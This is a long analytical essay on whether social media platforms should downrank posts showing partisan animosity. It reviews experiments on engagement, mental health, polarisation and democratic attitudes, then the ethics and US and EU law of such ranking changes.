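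People spent more time on X while their polarisation fell, which suggests that its feed may lie inside the frontier. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform is on the frontier. This is fair, but a platform's frontier depends on what it is trying to maximise. X might accept less time on the site in exchange for more replies, more advertising revenue or more frequent visits. Some of the rankers also added posts from outside the feed, so they did more than reorder the posts X had chosen.

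The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team does not know why X differed. One possibility is that people moved between platforms. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so someone who found Facebook duller might have spent some of the saved time on X. If so, X would gain less from changing its ranking alone, because Facebook and Reddit would still have their usual feeds.

### Hiding toxic posts

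The clearest evidence of a downside comes from an experiment on toxicity. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After recording their ordinary use for two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group. It hid posts, comments and replies that a classifier scored above 0.3, meaning about three in ten human raters would call them toxic. This removed 7% of what people would have seen and reduced the average toxicity of the text by 73%.

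Over six weeks, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The index combined time, reactions, posts, advertising views and several other measures. The effect was largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. (These figures are from the January 2025 version; Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026.)

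Hiding posts could have reduced engagement simply by disturbing a feed that the platform had optimised. The researchers checked this with a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw different posts and could choose to open the comments. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, even though they earned nothing extra for reading them, so toxicity apparently makes people curious. A change in subject matter is also unlikely to explain the result in the feeds, since ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) reports that the share of posts in each of 26 categories, including politics, barely changed.

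Downranking partisan animosity might harm engagement and user experience less than hiding toxic content does, because it affects different content. Toxicity and partisan animosity only partly overlap, and the extension on X did not change the comments under posts. Whether posts are hidden or downranked probably matters less, since few people scroll far enough to reach the posts that moved down.

#### Engagement is not the same as benefit

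The people who spent less time on Facebook and the other treated sites spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites, an increase of 22%. Much of this extra time went to other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that reduces toxicity when its rivals do not may therefore lose some of its users' time to them.

Extension users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. If a platform changed everyone's feed, users would see and write fewer toxic posts. Other people would benefit when users wrote fewer, but the platform would not earn anything from it directly.

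Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people can spend less time on a site without liking it less. They give the example of someone who hates seeing toxic posts but cannot resist reading the comments. More toxic posts would increase this person's engagement and make them worse off. The researchers tested this idea by asking people how much money they would need to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than a neutral one, but the evidence was only suggestive. For a profane post, there was no significant difference, and people found it more entertaining than a milder version.

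### Do people prefer the calmer feed?

Stray and colleagues asked participants four questions about their experiences on social media in the previous two weeks. The questions come from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of social media users. Across the five rankers, the combined answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01). This change is very small, but no smaller than the fall in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations.

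Most of the decline came from two rankers. The index fell by 0.068 standard deviations for Add News and 0.064 for Challenging Stereotypes. News is often depressing, and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant. The two rankers also showed people posts from accounts they did not follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The team adds that, unlike a company, it had no proper cycle of testing the rankers with users.

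The ranker that penalised toxic and divisive posts showed no significant decline in user experience. Add News, the only other ranker that significantly reduced polarisation, achieved a similar reduction but made the experience worse, so penalising toxic and divisive posts looks like the better choice for users. This is consistent with two other findings: Milli and colleagues' participants placed little value on the political tweets Twitter chose for them, and Northwestern University reports that users enjoyed the less toxic feed on Bluesky more.

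#### A possible cost to mental health

More worryingly, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts and comments worsened users' symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The experiment hid this content from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured symptoms with standard questionnaires.

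Another group had random posts hidden at a similar rate. Their mental health did not change, which suggests that the harm came from losing toxic content rather than from gaps in the feed. The researchers think that people who had toxic posts hidden lost contact with their social circle, because their loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the user's own side.

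These results partly conflict with the other experiments. Participants on X felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. People could feel calmer while scrolling and still become lonelier over several weeks, but the experiment on X was too short to detect that. The effect on mental health is also surprisingly large for a change to a desktop feed, so it needs replication before anyone treats it as an established harm of filtering.

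The study tested hiding both posts and comments. Downranking a stranger's attack on the other party may not have the same effect as removing a friend's angry comment. If the explanation about social contact is right, a platform could reduce the risk by using a smaller λ for friends' posts than for those from politicians and influencers. The researchers similarly suggest moderating peers more lightly.

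### Short-term losses and long-term retention

Platforms care about both how long people scroll today and retention, meaning whether people still use the site months later. A feed full of arguments might increase screen time today but gradually lead people to quit, so a calmer feed that seems dull at first might keep them for years. However, some users may come mainly for the arguments and would leave a calmer platform.

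In *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals* (2025), Tom Cunningham and colleagues review what platforms have learned about ranking. They conclude that ranking by engagement helps retain users, but that adding other signals, such as measures of quality or users' opinions of individual posts, can improve retention further. This suggests that some platforms could give up a little predicted engagement and keep more users. However, this evidence is about quality signals in general, and a penalty for partisan animosity may not have the same effect.

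Stray and colleagues say that, in the industry's experience, users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. The experiment on X changed feeds for seven days and the one on toxicity and engagement for six weeks, so both probably measured early reactions. The Challenge ran for up to six months, so its results on time spent are a better guide to long-run effects. But its participants kept their ordinary feeds on their phones, so whether they kept using a platform did not depend only on the new rankers.

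### What a platform could expect to lose

A platform that applies a strong penalty like the one on X can reasonably plan for users to spend up to about 10% less time on it on desktop computers. The estimates for Facebook and Reddit are between 7% and 10%, and the estimate from the downranking experiment on X is also about 10%, though it is uncertain. A loss is not inevitable, as the Challenge's increase on X shows. A much weaker penalty would probably reduce the loss.

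Time spent on a platform is a poor guide to its advertising revenue, however. In the toxicity experiment, the time users spent on Facebook fell by 9%, but the number of advertisements they saw fell by 27%. Using average advertising prices, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that Facebook and Twitter together lost $440 in revenue from the participants over the six weeks. The researchers assume that prices would stay the same, but advertisers might pay more to appear beside less hostile posts. Nobody has measured the effect of downranking partisan animosity on advertising revenue.

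Most social media use takes place on phones, which none of these browser extensions could reach. People scroll differently on a small screen, and a hostile post near the top may matter more if they open an app for only a minute at a time. A platform could settle both this question and the one about retention by randomly assigning users different values of λ on all their devices for at least six months, then comparing how many users in each group were still active and how much advertising revenue they produced.

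## How large and lasting are the effects, and do they matter for democracy?

Moving hostile posts down on X warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point thermometer. Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3 after the 2024 election, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*. A Republican who started at that average would end at 32.4, and would need more than nine such changes to reach the neutral point of 50.

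### From degrees to years

Researchers often convert these effects into years of polarisation:

years = effect ÷ average yearly change in the national ratings

Voelkel and colleagues derive the yearly figure from a 21.9-point rise in Americans' animosity towards the other party between 1978 and 2016, or about 0.6 points a year (21.9 ÷ 38 = 0.58). The 25 short treatments in their survey experiment lowered animosity by an average of 5.0 points, which they equate with about eight years of the rise.

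Piccardi and colleagues convert their 2.11 degrees into three years, and the 2.48-degree cooling in the parallel experiment into 3.6 years. Both figures imply a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year. Stray and colleagues use 0.6, so the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge convert to two and a half years.

The figures of three years and two and a half years are not directly comparable, because the first describes warmth towards the other party and the second describes the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. These measures have changed at different rates. The gap grew by 18.2 degrees over the same 38 years, or 0.48 a year, according to Iyengar and colleagues' figures. The table repeats the conversion with the matching rate for each measure.

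| Study | Measure | Effect in degrees | Years, as published | Years, with the matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 2.11 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Stray and colleagues | Gap between the parties | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Voelkel and colleagues | Animosity towards the other party | 5.0 | 8 | 8.7 |

Even with matching rates, the first two rows are not directly comparable, because part of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people cooling towards their own party. The estimated warming towards the other party in the Challenge was about 0.7 degrees, equivalent to a little over one year of the national trend, compared with nearly four years for downranking on X.

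Converting the estimates to years also hides how uncertain they are. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of downranking on X, when converted, runs from about three months to seven years.

### Testing the conversion

Polarisation does not rise steadily, so dividing the effect of downranking by an average annual increase does not make sense. Animosity rose by 7% between 2016 and 2020, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). If that means about seven points on the thermometer, the rate was nearly 1.8 points a year, and downranking on X reversed 14 months of polarisation rather than three years. Between 2012 and 2016, the gap between the parties narrowed, so there was no increase to reverse.

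A more serious problem is that the conversion equates a response after one week with a change that built up over decades and stayed. Whether the response offsets years of that change depends on whether it lasts.

The national trend is also an average over all partisans, while the experiment on X covered only people who use the site on a computer and see a fair amount of politics there. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of American partisans are in that group. If downranking warmed all of them by 2.11 degrees and affected nobody else, the national average would rise by 0.11 degrees, about as much as it changes in two months.

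The effects can also be measured in money, which does not depend on any trend. Voelkel and colleagues gave participants 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. Untreated participants gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. Treatments that warmed people's ratings of the other party more also tended to make them more generous (a correlation of 0.83), so the ratings reflect something about behaviour. If downranking increased generosity in the same proportion to warmth, its two-degree effect would correspond to giving about one extra cent.

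### Short treatments are stronger but fade

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and showing people calls for civility from party leaders. On average, they reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, about two and a half times the effect of downranking on X.

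The comparison slightly favors the 77 treatments over reranked feeds. Most of the treatments were one-off exercises, and Voelkel and colleagues warn that people may be less attentive to such material outside a paid survey. A reranked feed reaches people who are scrolling for their own reasons and do not know what has changed.

The stronger effects faded within weeks. Dartmouth reports that 75% of the initial improvement disappeared after one week and nearly all of it after two. Voelkel and colleagues found somewhat slower decay when they surveyed 8,644 of their participants again after about two weeks. They followed up ten treatments, including the seven that had reduced animosity most. Six still had a significant effect, and on average 32% of the original reduction remained. The two results are compatible if, as Voelkel and colleagues suggest, larger effects are more likely to last.

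Holliday and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effects of the same treatments in two experiments. In one, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the reductions substantially larger or longer-lasting. They conclude that such treatments are "not, on their own, a scalable solution", and that lasting change will probably require different behaviour from politicians and different incentives.

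In *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, the sociologist Turgut Keskintürk (2025) offers an explanation for the decay. Keskintürk argues that a one-off experiment briefly brings certain considerations to mind but leaves people's dispositions unchanged, because those form early in life and are stable. On this view, someone who has just watched a video about a likeable opponent answers the next question with that person in mind, but a week later answers as before.

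### Does a changed feed keep working?

If the effect on X faded as fast as the effects of the treatments that Holliday and colleagues reviewed, only about half a degree would remain a week after participants removed the extension. A platform, however, would have no reason to stop reranking feeds. Stray and colleagues say the main advantage of ranking over short treatments is that a new ranker can reach every user at once and run indefinitely. They describe it as the kind of structural change that critics of one-off treatments call for. Voelkel and colleagues also list feed algorithms as a promising way to repeat a treatment.

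The test of booster shots is a reason not to expect too much from repeated exposure. If the effects do not add up, a calmer feed may keep people's feelings two degrees warmer without ever making them four degrees warmer. People might also get used to the calmer feed, and their feelings might drift back toward where they started. The experiment on X cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it altered feeds for only seven days and Piccardi's team gave the final survey the day after the changes ended.

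The Challenge provides better evidence because it ran for longer than the roughly three months that users typically need to adjust to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues therefore suspect that they measured a settled response. This is plausible but uncertain, because three of the five rankers started late and had run for only about three months by the final survey. The three-month figure also comes from users' reactions to product changes, and feelings about a political party may change at a different pace.

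The Challenge makes it unlikely that a large effect builds up over time, because its rankers ran for several months and changed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. But it is weak evidence that the effect of downranking shrinks, since it used different rankers and its participants spent only a few minutes a day on the altered feeds.

### If everyone's feed changed

In all these experiments, a small number of people saw an altered feed while everybody else kept the usual one. A platform could change the ranking for all users, on phones as well, and people might then write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one they measured. They cite experiments in which less polarised people went on to like and share less polarising content, so each user's calmer feed would make other users' feeds slightly calmer too. They also expect journalists,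 politicians and other prominent posters to adapt if constructive posts reach more people.

#### How much could users' own posts add?

The earlier experiment on toxic content gives a rough idea of how ordinary users would respond. Hiding toxic text cut the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%, and their own posts and comments on Twitter became 25% less toxic. That works out to about a 3.4% drop in the toxicity of what people wrote for each 10% drop in the toxicity of what they saw.

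Two equations describe the effects on a whole platform. Let S be the number of hostile posts users see and W the number they write, each as a share of its original level. Let c be the share of hostile posts that the ranker keeps users from seeing, and r the strength of users' response, here 25 ÷ 73 = 0.34.

S = (1 − c) × W

W = 1 − r × (1 − S)

The first equation says that people see whatever is written, minus what the ranker moves out of reach. The second says that they write less when they see less. Solving the two together gives

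W = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − r × (1 − c))

| Cut in exposure from ranking alone | Fall in hostile posts written | Total cut in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 34% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 91% | 32% | 94% |

With a penalty as strong as the one on X, users would write about a third fewer hostile posts, but readers would hardly notice the difference in their feeds because the ranker would already have moved nearly all such posts out of sight. This drop in hostile posting would affect feeds most when the penalty is mild. If a platform cut exposure by a quarter, for example, the drop in posting would bring the total cut to a third. With a strong penalty, the benefit would appear mainly in places the ranker does not reach, such as comments, private messages and other platforms.

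The calculation assumes that people respond to partisan animosity as they do to toxicity, and the evidence on that response is mixed. In the Bluesky experiment, people whose feeds contained more toxic posts did not post more hostile material. If r is close to zero, the feedback disappears.

#### What posters learn

The equations leave out the rewards for posting. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that research has concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and has neglected its effect on what people post. A ranker gives some messages more attention, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed. An experiment can therefore correctly find no short-term change in readers' opinions even if the ranker is doing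 serious damage.

Clementson's article is a commentary on misinformation, not a new experiment, but its argument applies equally well to hostile posts. It also describes an effect that the browser-extension studies could not have produced. The experiment on X moved hostile posts down for about 360 people, far too few for a politician with a million followers to notice any loss of attention.

The same argument can also imply a smaller effect, because writers can lower their hostility scores either by being less hostile or by evading the classifier. The platform's own figures would look the same in both cases.

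People can also spend their time elsewhere, as participants in the toxicity experiment did. If a platform's most hostile users left for a rival, the remaining users would be warmer on average towards the other party, even if nobody's feelings had changed. The rival would gain an audience more receptive to attacks.

Users' awareness of the downranking could also matter. A platform would struggle to hide a change that applied to all its users, and some might resent it as censorship, as participants apparently did with the warning labels on the mock feed.

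No one can add up these influences from existing data. The incentives for prominent posters could outweigh the rest, because a few accounts supply much of the political content that others read. But whether those incentives help depends on how hard the classifier is to fool.

### Do warmer feelings protect democracy?

Much of the concern about partisan animosity comes from the belief that it endangers democracy. According to this argument, people who detest the other party will excuse cheating or violence by their own side to keep that party out of power. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, describe a heated debate in which some scholars expect dire consequences and others doubt that such hostility weakens support for democratic norms.

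#### Thirty years of warming with no effect on norms

The best-known challenge comes from Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*. They ran five experiments, four of which used a trust game. One player receives money and chooses how much to send to a second player. That amount triples, and the second player chooses how much to return. Participants always played second, with someone they believed belonged to the other party. In each of three rounds, the first player sent participants in one group a large share of the money, apparently trusting them despite their party, and sent those in the other group nothing.

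The generous version made participants feel much warmer towards the other party. Across the five experiments, which had 12,341 participants in total, Broockman and colleagues estimate that they reversed the equivalent of three decades of polarisation. That is about ten times the figure Piccardi and colleagues give for downranking. Participants also became more comfortable with the idea of personal contact with the other party's supporters.

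But their political judgements did not change. They were no less willing to see their own side break democratic norms or use violence. They gave similar estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths, which partisans might have distorted to favour their side. Some participants were also shown how their member of Congress had voted on three issues. Warmer feelings towards the other party did not change how people judged a representative from their own party after seeing those votes, or how much they valued cooperation between the parties.

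Broockman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing abstract questions from concrete ones. When people are asked how they would feel about a neighbour from the other party, they can base their answer on little besides their feelings about that party. When they judge a real politician, they can also consider the economy, the candidate's policies and their own voting habits, so their general dislike of the other party matters less.

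The study measured attitudes immediately after the game, so it could have missed effects that build up over years. The game was also better at making people warmer than at making them colder. Growing hostility may damage support for democracy even if a brief improvement in feelings does not repair it.

#### The megastudy's more mixed answer

Voelkel and colleagues' large survey experiment supports part of this challenge. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. Some reduced one of these attitudes but increased another. Telling people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict reduced animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study, but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. Showing people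 what happens when democracies collapse reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

Voelkel and colleagues found that treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that disliking the other party has little effect on whether people approve of breaking the rules, but makes them less willing to vote against a bad candidate from their own party, because doing so helps the other party win.

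However, the link may depend on a large change in feelings. Only the four treatments that reduced animosity most, by 9 to 10.5 points, also produced a significant fall in support for undemocratic candidates. Voelkel and colleagues think this may explain why earlier work with weaker treatments found no effect. It would also explain why downranking on X had no detectable effect on this attitude, since it changed feelings by only two degrees. But this explanation fits the trust game less well, because that game changed people's feelings a great deal.

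#### Evidence from other countries

The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies by Harteveld and colleagues (2026). They told some participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to write down at least three similarities. Where this worked, participants' feelings toward opponents warmed by 3 to 10 points. They became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarisation is dangerous.

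The results varied by country. The exercise barely changed feelings in France, Spain or Brazil, and in Italy warmer feelings did not strengthen support for democracy. The United States also showed no clear benefit. Berntzen suggests that polarisation there may be too high for an experiment to reduce, and warns against concluding that polarisation is harmless. But other American experiments, including the trust game and downranking on X, did reduce polarisation without changing support for democratic norms. A better explanation may be that Americans' views on democratic norms are so closely tied to party loyalty that changing how people feel does not affect them. If so, the American results may be a poor guide to other countries, where downranking could do more for democracy.

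#### Other routes from feeds to democratic attitudes

A feed might also affect support for democracy without making people warmer toward the other party. The megastudy treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices asked participants to guess how many of the other party's supporters would back undemocratic actions, then showed them that the real number was much lower. Participants' own support for such practices fell by 5.8 points. People seem more willing to break democratic rules when they expect the other side to.

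Voelkel and colleagues suspect that social media feeds contribute to this fear by giving prominence to extreme voices who do not represent their party. Downranking those voices could therefore make the other side look less threatening. So far, the evidence does not support this. Stray and colleagues found that the new rankers did not change participants' estimates of support for partisan violence.

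Feed ranking might also affect democracy by changing what politicians say. One treatment in the megastudy was a real campaign advertisement in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result. It reduced support for both undemocratic practices and partisan violence by about two points. If a platform's ranking rewarded politicians more for such messages than for attacks, the change in what they posted might help democracy more than any change in how warmly readers felt toward the other party. The feed experiments could not test this because they were too small to change what politicians gain from a post.

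## Should platforms downrank such posts, and who should decide?

Downranking seems to make people slightly warmer towards the other party, but a platform that applied it to everyone would be deciding how widely millions of political opinions are seen. Critics call this censorship or manipulation, and worry that it would make justified anger less visible or favour one party. Supporters usually reply that every ranking favours some posts over others, so platforms should choose their values openly. That is a good argument against the idea that engagement ranking is neutral, but it doesn't settle which values a platform should choose or who should choose them.

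### Quiet censorship

An author usually finds out when a platform removes their post, but if the platform moves it from position 3 to position 123, the author sees only that fewer people reply and can't tell whether the post was downranked or readers found it dull.

Defenders of downranking answer that the post stays on the author's profile, and that nobody has a right to the top of a stranger's feed. This is a good defence of a mild penalty, such as the 0.75 multiplier that X has used for other purposes. It is a weaker defence of a penalty like the one in the experiment on X, which put hostile posts so far down the feed that most readers would never reach them.

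Jia and colleagues asked people who had used their mock feed how much they agreed with four statements, including that the platform threatened users' freedom of expression and that it tried to manipulate them. Only the warning labels caused concern. People who saw them scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher on perceived threat than people who used the downranking feed.

Supporters can cite this as a sign that people don't regard downranking as censorship, but the comparison partly measures how noticeable each change was. Participants could see the labels, while nothing on the page revealed the downranking, so they couldn't object to it. A fairer test would explain the ranking to participants before asking the same questions.

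A platform could partly address the objection by telling users when it downranks their posts and letting them appeal. This would make the censorship less hidden, but it would probably also provoke more of the resentment that the labels caused.

### Justified anger

Anger at a party can be well founded. If a governing party protects a minister who takes bribes, voters have good reason to be furious, and their fury may lead them to protest or vote. The commentary from Stanford HAI raises this problem as an open question: when should a platform downrank speech that increases partisan animosity, and when should it amplify such speech?

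One defense of downranking posts that score high for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) is that it leaves most political posts alone, and that a writer can condemn a minister for taking a bribe without despising the people who voted for the minister's party. But a post that expresses both the accusation and the contempt may be the one that moves people to protest, and the classifier does not check whether an accusation is true.

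A narrower rule would reduce the problem. Consider two invented posts:

> The minister took bribes and her whole party is covering for her. Throw them out!

> Everyone who votes for her party is scum.

Some partisan posts attack politicians, who hold power, while others attack fellow citizens. A platform could downrank only posts that show contempt for ordinary voters or support violence or overturning elections. Many attacks on politicians would then keep their rank, including false and vicious ones. Nobody has tested whether this narrower rule would warm readers' feelings toward the other party as much as downranking both kinds of post did.

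### One rule for two parties

The classifier flagged a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats', and nobody knows how much of the difference is bias. Even a perfect classifier would move down more posts from whichever side wrote more hostile ones. Evening out the totals would also be unfair, because the platform would treat similar posts differently depending on which side wrote them. Suppose supporters of each party write 1,000 political posts, of which 300 from one side and 200 from the other are hostile. To move down 200 from each side, the platform would have to leave 100 hostile posts in place that it would have moved down if the other side had written them.

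Treating identical posts identically is easier to defend, because authors can avoid the penalty by writing differently. But this defence holds only if error rates are similar for both parties, and checking that requires human-labelled tests that are still missing. People who report abuse need separate protection, because they often quote the threats they receive.

A rule can also treat the parties alike without being neutral between opinions. Penalising support for political violence disfavours a view that nearly everybody rejects. Penalising opposition to bipartisan cooperation is much more contentious, since a voter may believe that their party should refuse to compromise on abortion or immigration. A platform could drop that item from the score, though it may be the one most closely linked to colder feelings toward the other party.

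### Changing feelings without telling people

Participants in the experiments on X had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. If a platform downranked these posts, ordinary users would not have agreed to anything so specific, and most would probably never notice. Many critics consider changing citizens' feelings about a political party in this way to be manipulation, even if the change is for the better.

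The usual defense of downranking is that engagement ranking changes people's feelings too. This is fair, since adding hostile posts to people's feeds on X made them colder towards the other party. But engagement ranking changes feelings as a side effect, while a platform that downranks hostile posts to make people warmer does so intentionally. Most people judge intentional influence more strictly, particularly in politics.

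Telling users about downranking removes much of the objection that it manipulates them. A reader who knows that a newspaper refuses to print insults isn't being manipulated by its letters page, and a user who knows the ranking rule and can switch it off is in a similar position. However, the experiments on X did not tell participants which posts the software was moving, so it isn't known whether downranking works as well when people are aware of it.

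Disclosure doesn't remove the danger of misuse. If a platform turned the penalty for hostility into a bonus, the same software would spread hostile posts. A platform could also penalize only one party's posts in the month before an election. No individual user could detect this from their own feed, so outside auditors would have to compare many feeds.

### Does every ranking embody values?

Stanford HAI's commentary argues that "there is no 'neutral' here", because engagement ranking already treats some content as good. A federal judge in California took nearly the opposite view in August 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for children, and called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". On this view, a platform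 that promotes cat videos is only predicting that the user will watch them, whereas deciding to bar posts about self-harm carries a "moral valence".

What X's feed reflects about its users depends on which actions the company chooses to count and how much weight it gives them. When replies counted far more than likes, X's ranker could promote posts that users argued with over posts that they enjoyed. This evidence fits poorly with the view that feeds simply mirror what users want.

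Davila's distinction still matters, though. An engineer who sets the weight for replies makes a choice with political effects but does not have to judge any political opinion, and a chronological feed involves even less judgement by the company. A team that writes the prompt for "support for undemocratic practices" does have to judge political opinions. Every ranking embodies values, but some involve far more political judgement than others, and those need more justification.

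Stating the values behind a ranking rule openly doesn't justify them. A platform that announced it would downrank all Republicans would be transparent and still unfair. Supporters of downranking therefore have to defend their particular rule, which is easiest when it targets calls to violence and hardest when it targets one-sided arguments.

### What Meta, X and Bluesky do

A company can quickly change its policy on political posts, as Meta did. In 2023, according to Stanford HAI, Meta said that amplifying political content was not a goal for Threads. In January 2025 it announced that it would recommend more political content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using people's behaviour to judge how much they wanted. Both policies concern the amount of political content, which includes calm posts about taxes as well as attacks on voters.

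Since 2023, X has limited the visibility of some posts that break its rules, under a policy called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". The rules forbid threats of violence, but the rule on hateful conduct protects people on grounds such as race and religion, not party membership, so a post calling the other party's voters traitors does not break it. X's reported changes to how it weighs replies may have reduced the reach of such posts more than this policy has.

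Bluesky leaves more of the choice to users. They can pick feeds made by outside developers, subscribe to independent labelling services, and hide the posts those services flag. Anyone with the skills could offer a feed there that downranks partisan animosity, much as Brady and colleagues did with toxicity.

### What the law allows

#### The United States

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, and it protects companies' own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law forbade platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, and defined censoring to include "de-boost" and denying "equal access or visibility". It would probably have banned much of the downranking described here, since a post that supports political violence and one that opposes it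 express different viewpoints on the same subject.

The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The majority wrote that a state "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market". Masnick and Gellis (2026) report on Techdirt, a technology policy site, that the Florida case is going to trial before a judge who again treats moderation as protected.

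In a footnote, the majority set aside feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest describes this as an exception for algorithms that express nothing, though the justices did not rule on it. Lower courts are now working out what it means:

- In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, accepted that some personalised feeds may be expressive but said the answer depends on the facts of each.
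- EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued in a brief on the California law that ranking based on users' behaviour is not expressive, and Davila reached a similar conclusion.
- Masnick (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.
- Law professors have told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment protects judgements about "both what to say and how to say it", according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

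A feed that subtracts a hostility penalty from predicted engagement combines both kinds of ranking. Courts could decide that the engagement part is unprotected, but the penalty applies the same standard to every user's feed, so it closely resembles the choices that the Supreme Court protected. American platforms are therefore probably free to downrank hostile posts. Courts would very likely strike down a law that required them to, because most partisan hostility is lawful speech.

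This protection may weaken the one platforms get from Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes a case against TikTok in which another appeals court suggested that the more a recommendation counts as the platform's own speech, the less Section 230 protects it. The legal risk is probably greater for promoting a harmful post than for downranking an insult.

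#### The European Union

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks that their services create, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks, which may include changing their recommender systems, and to consider how the measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A platform could present downranking partisan animosity as such a measure, but the Act does not ban partisan animosity or require platforms to downrank it.

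Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but not to make it the default. Article 38 therefore lets people opt out of personalisation but doesn't specifically protect them from hostile posts, which can appear in that feed too.

The act is more specific about what platforms must tell authors. Under Article 17, platforms must generally give reasons when they demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. If a platform instead treats hostility as one ranking signal among many, it may only have to describe the signal in its terms, under Article 27. Authors would then be told that the signal exists, but not that it had affected their post.

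American courts have disagreed about whether the law can require such explanations, as the Florida and Texas laws both did. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome and would discourage protected speech, while another thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had. The Supreme Court left this unresolved as well.

### Who should hold the control?

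Very few people change default settings, according to Stanford HAI's commentary, so the default largely determines how many people a ranking rule affects. The people who read the most hostile posts may be the least likely to turn on a filter for them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 heavy readers of politics each see 40 hostile posts a day and the other 80 each see five, for a total of 1,200 views a day. The filter hides 91% of hostile posts from anyone who has it on, as in the experiment on X.

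| Arrangement | Heavy readers with the filter on | Other users with the filter on | Fall in views of hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting that users have to find | 1 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 9% |
| A question that every user must answer | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 36% |
| On by default, with an off switch | 14 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 71% |

In the second row, more than half of users have the filter, but views of hostile posts fall by only about a third. A voluntary filter could still help some weak partisans. The effect of downranking on the mock feed was clearer among them, and they may be more willing than committed partisans to try a calmer feed.

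#### The user

People say they want more control over their feeds than they use. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which reported the survey on 30 August, adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age. It also suggests that frequent users learn to like the algorithm, which is plausible, but people who already like the algorithm may also spend more time on social media.

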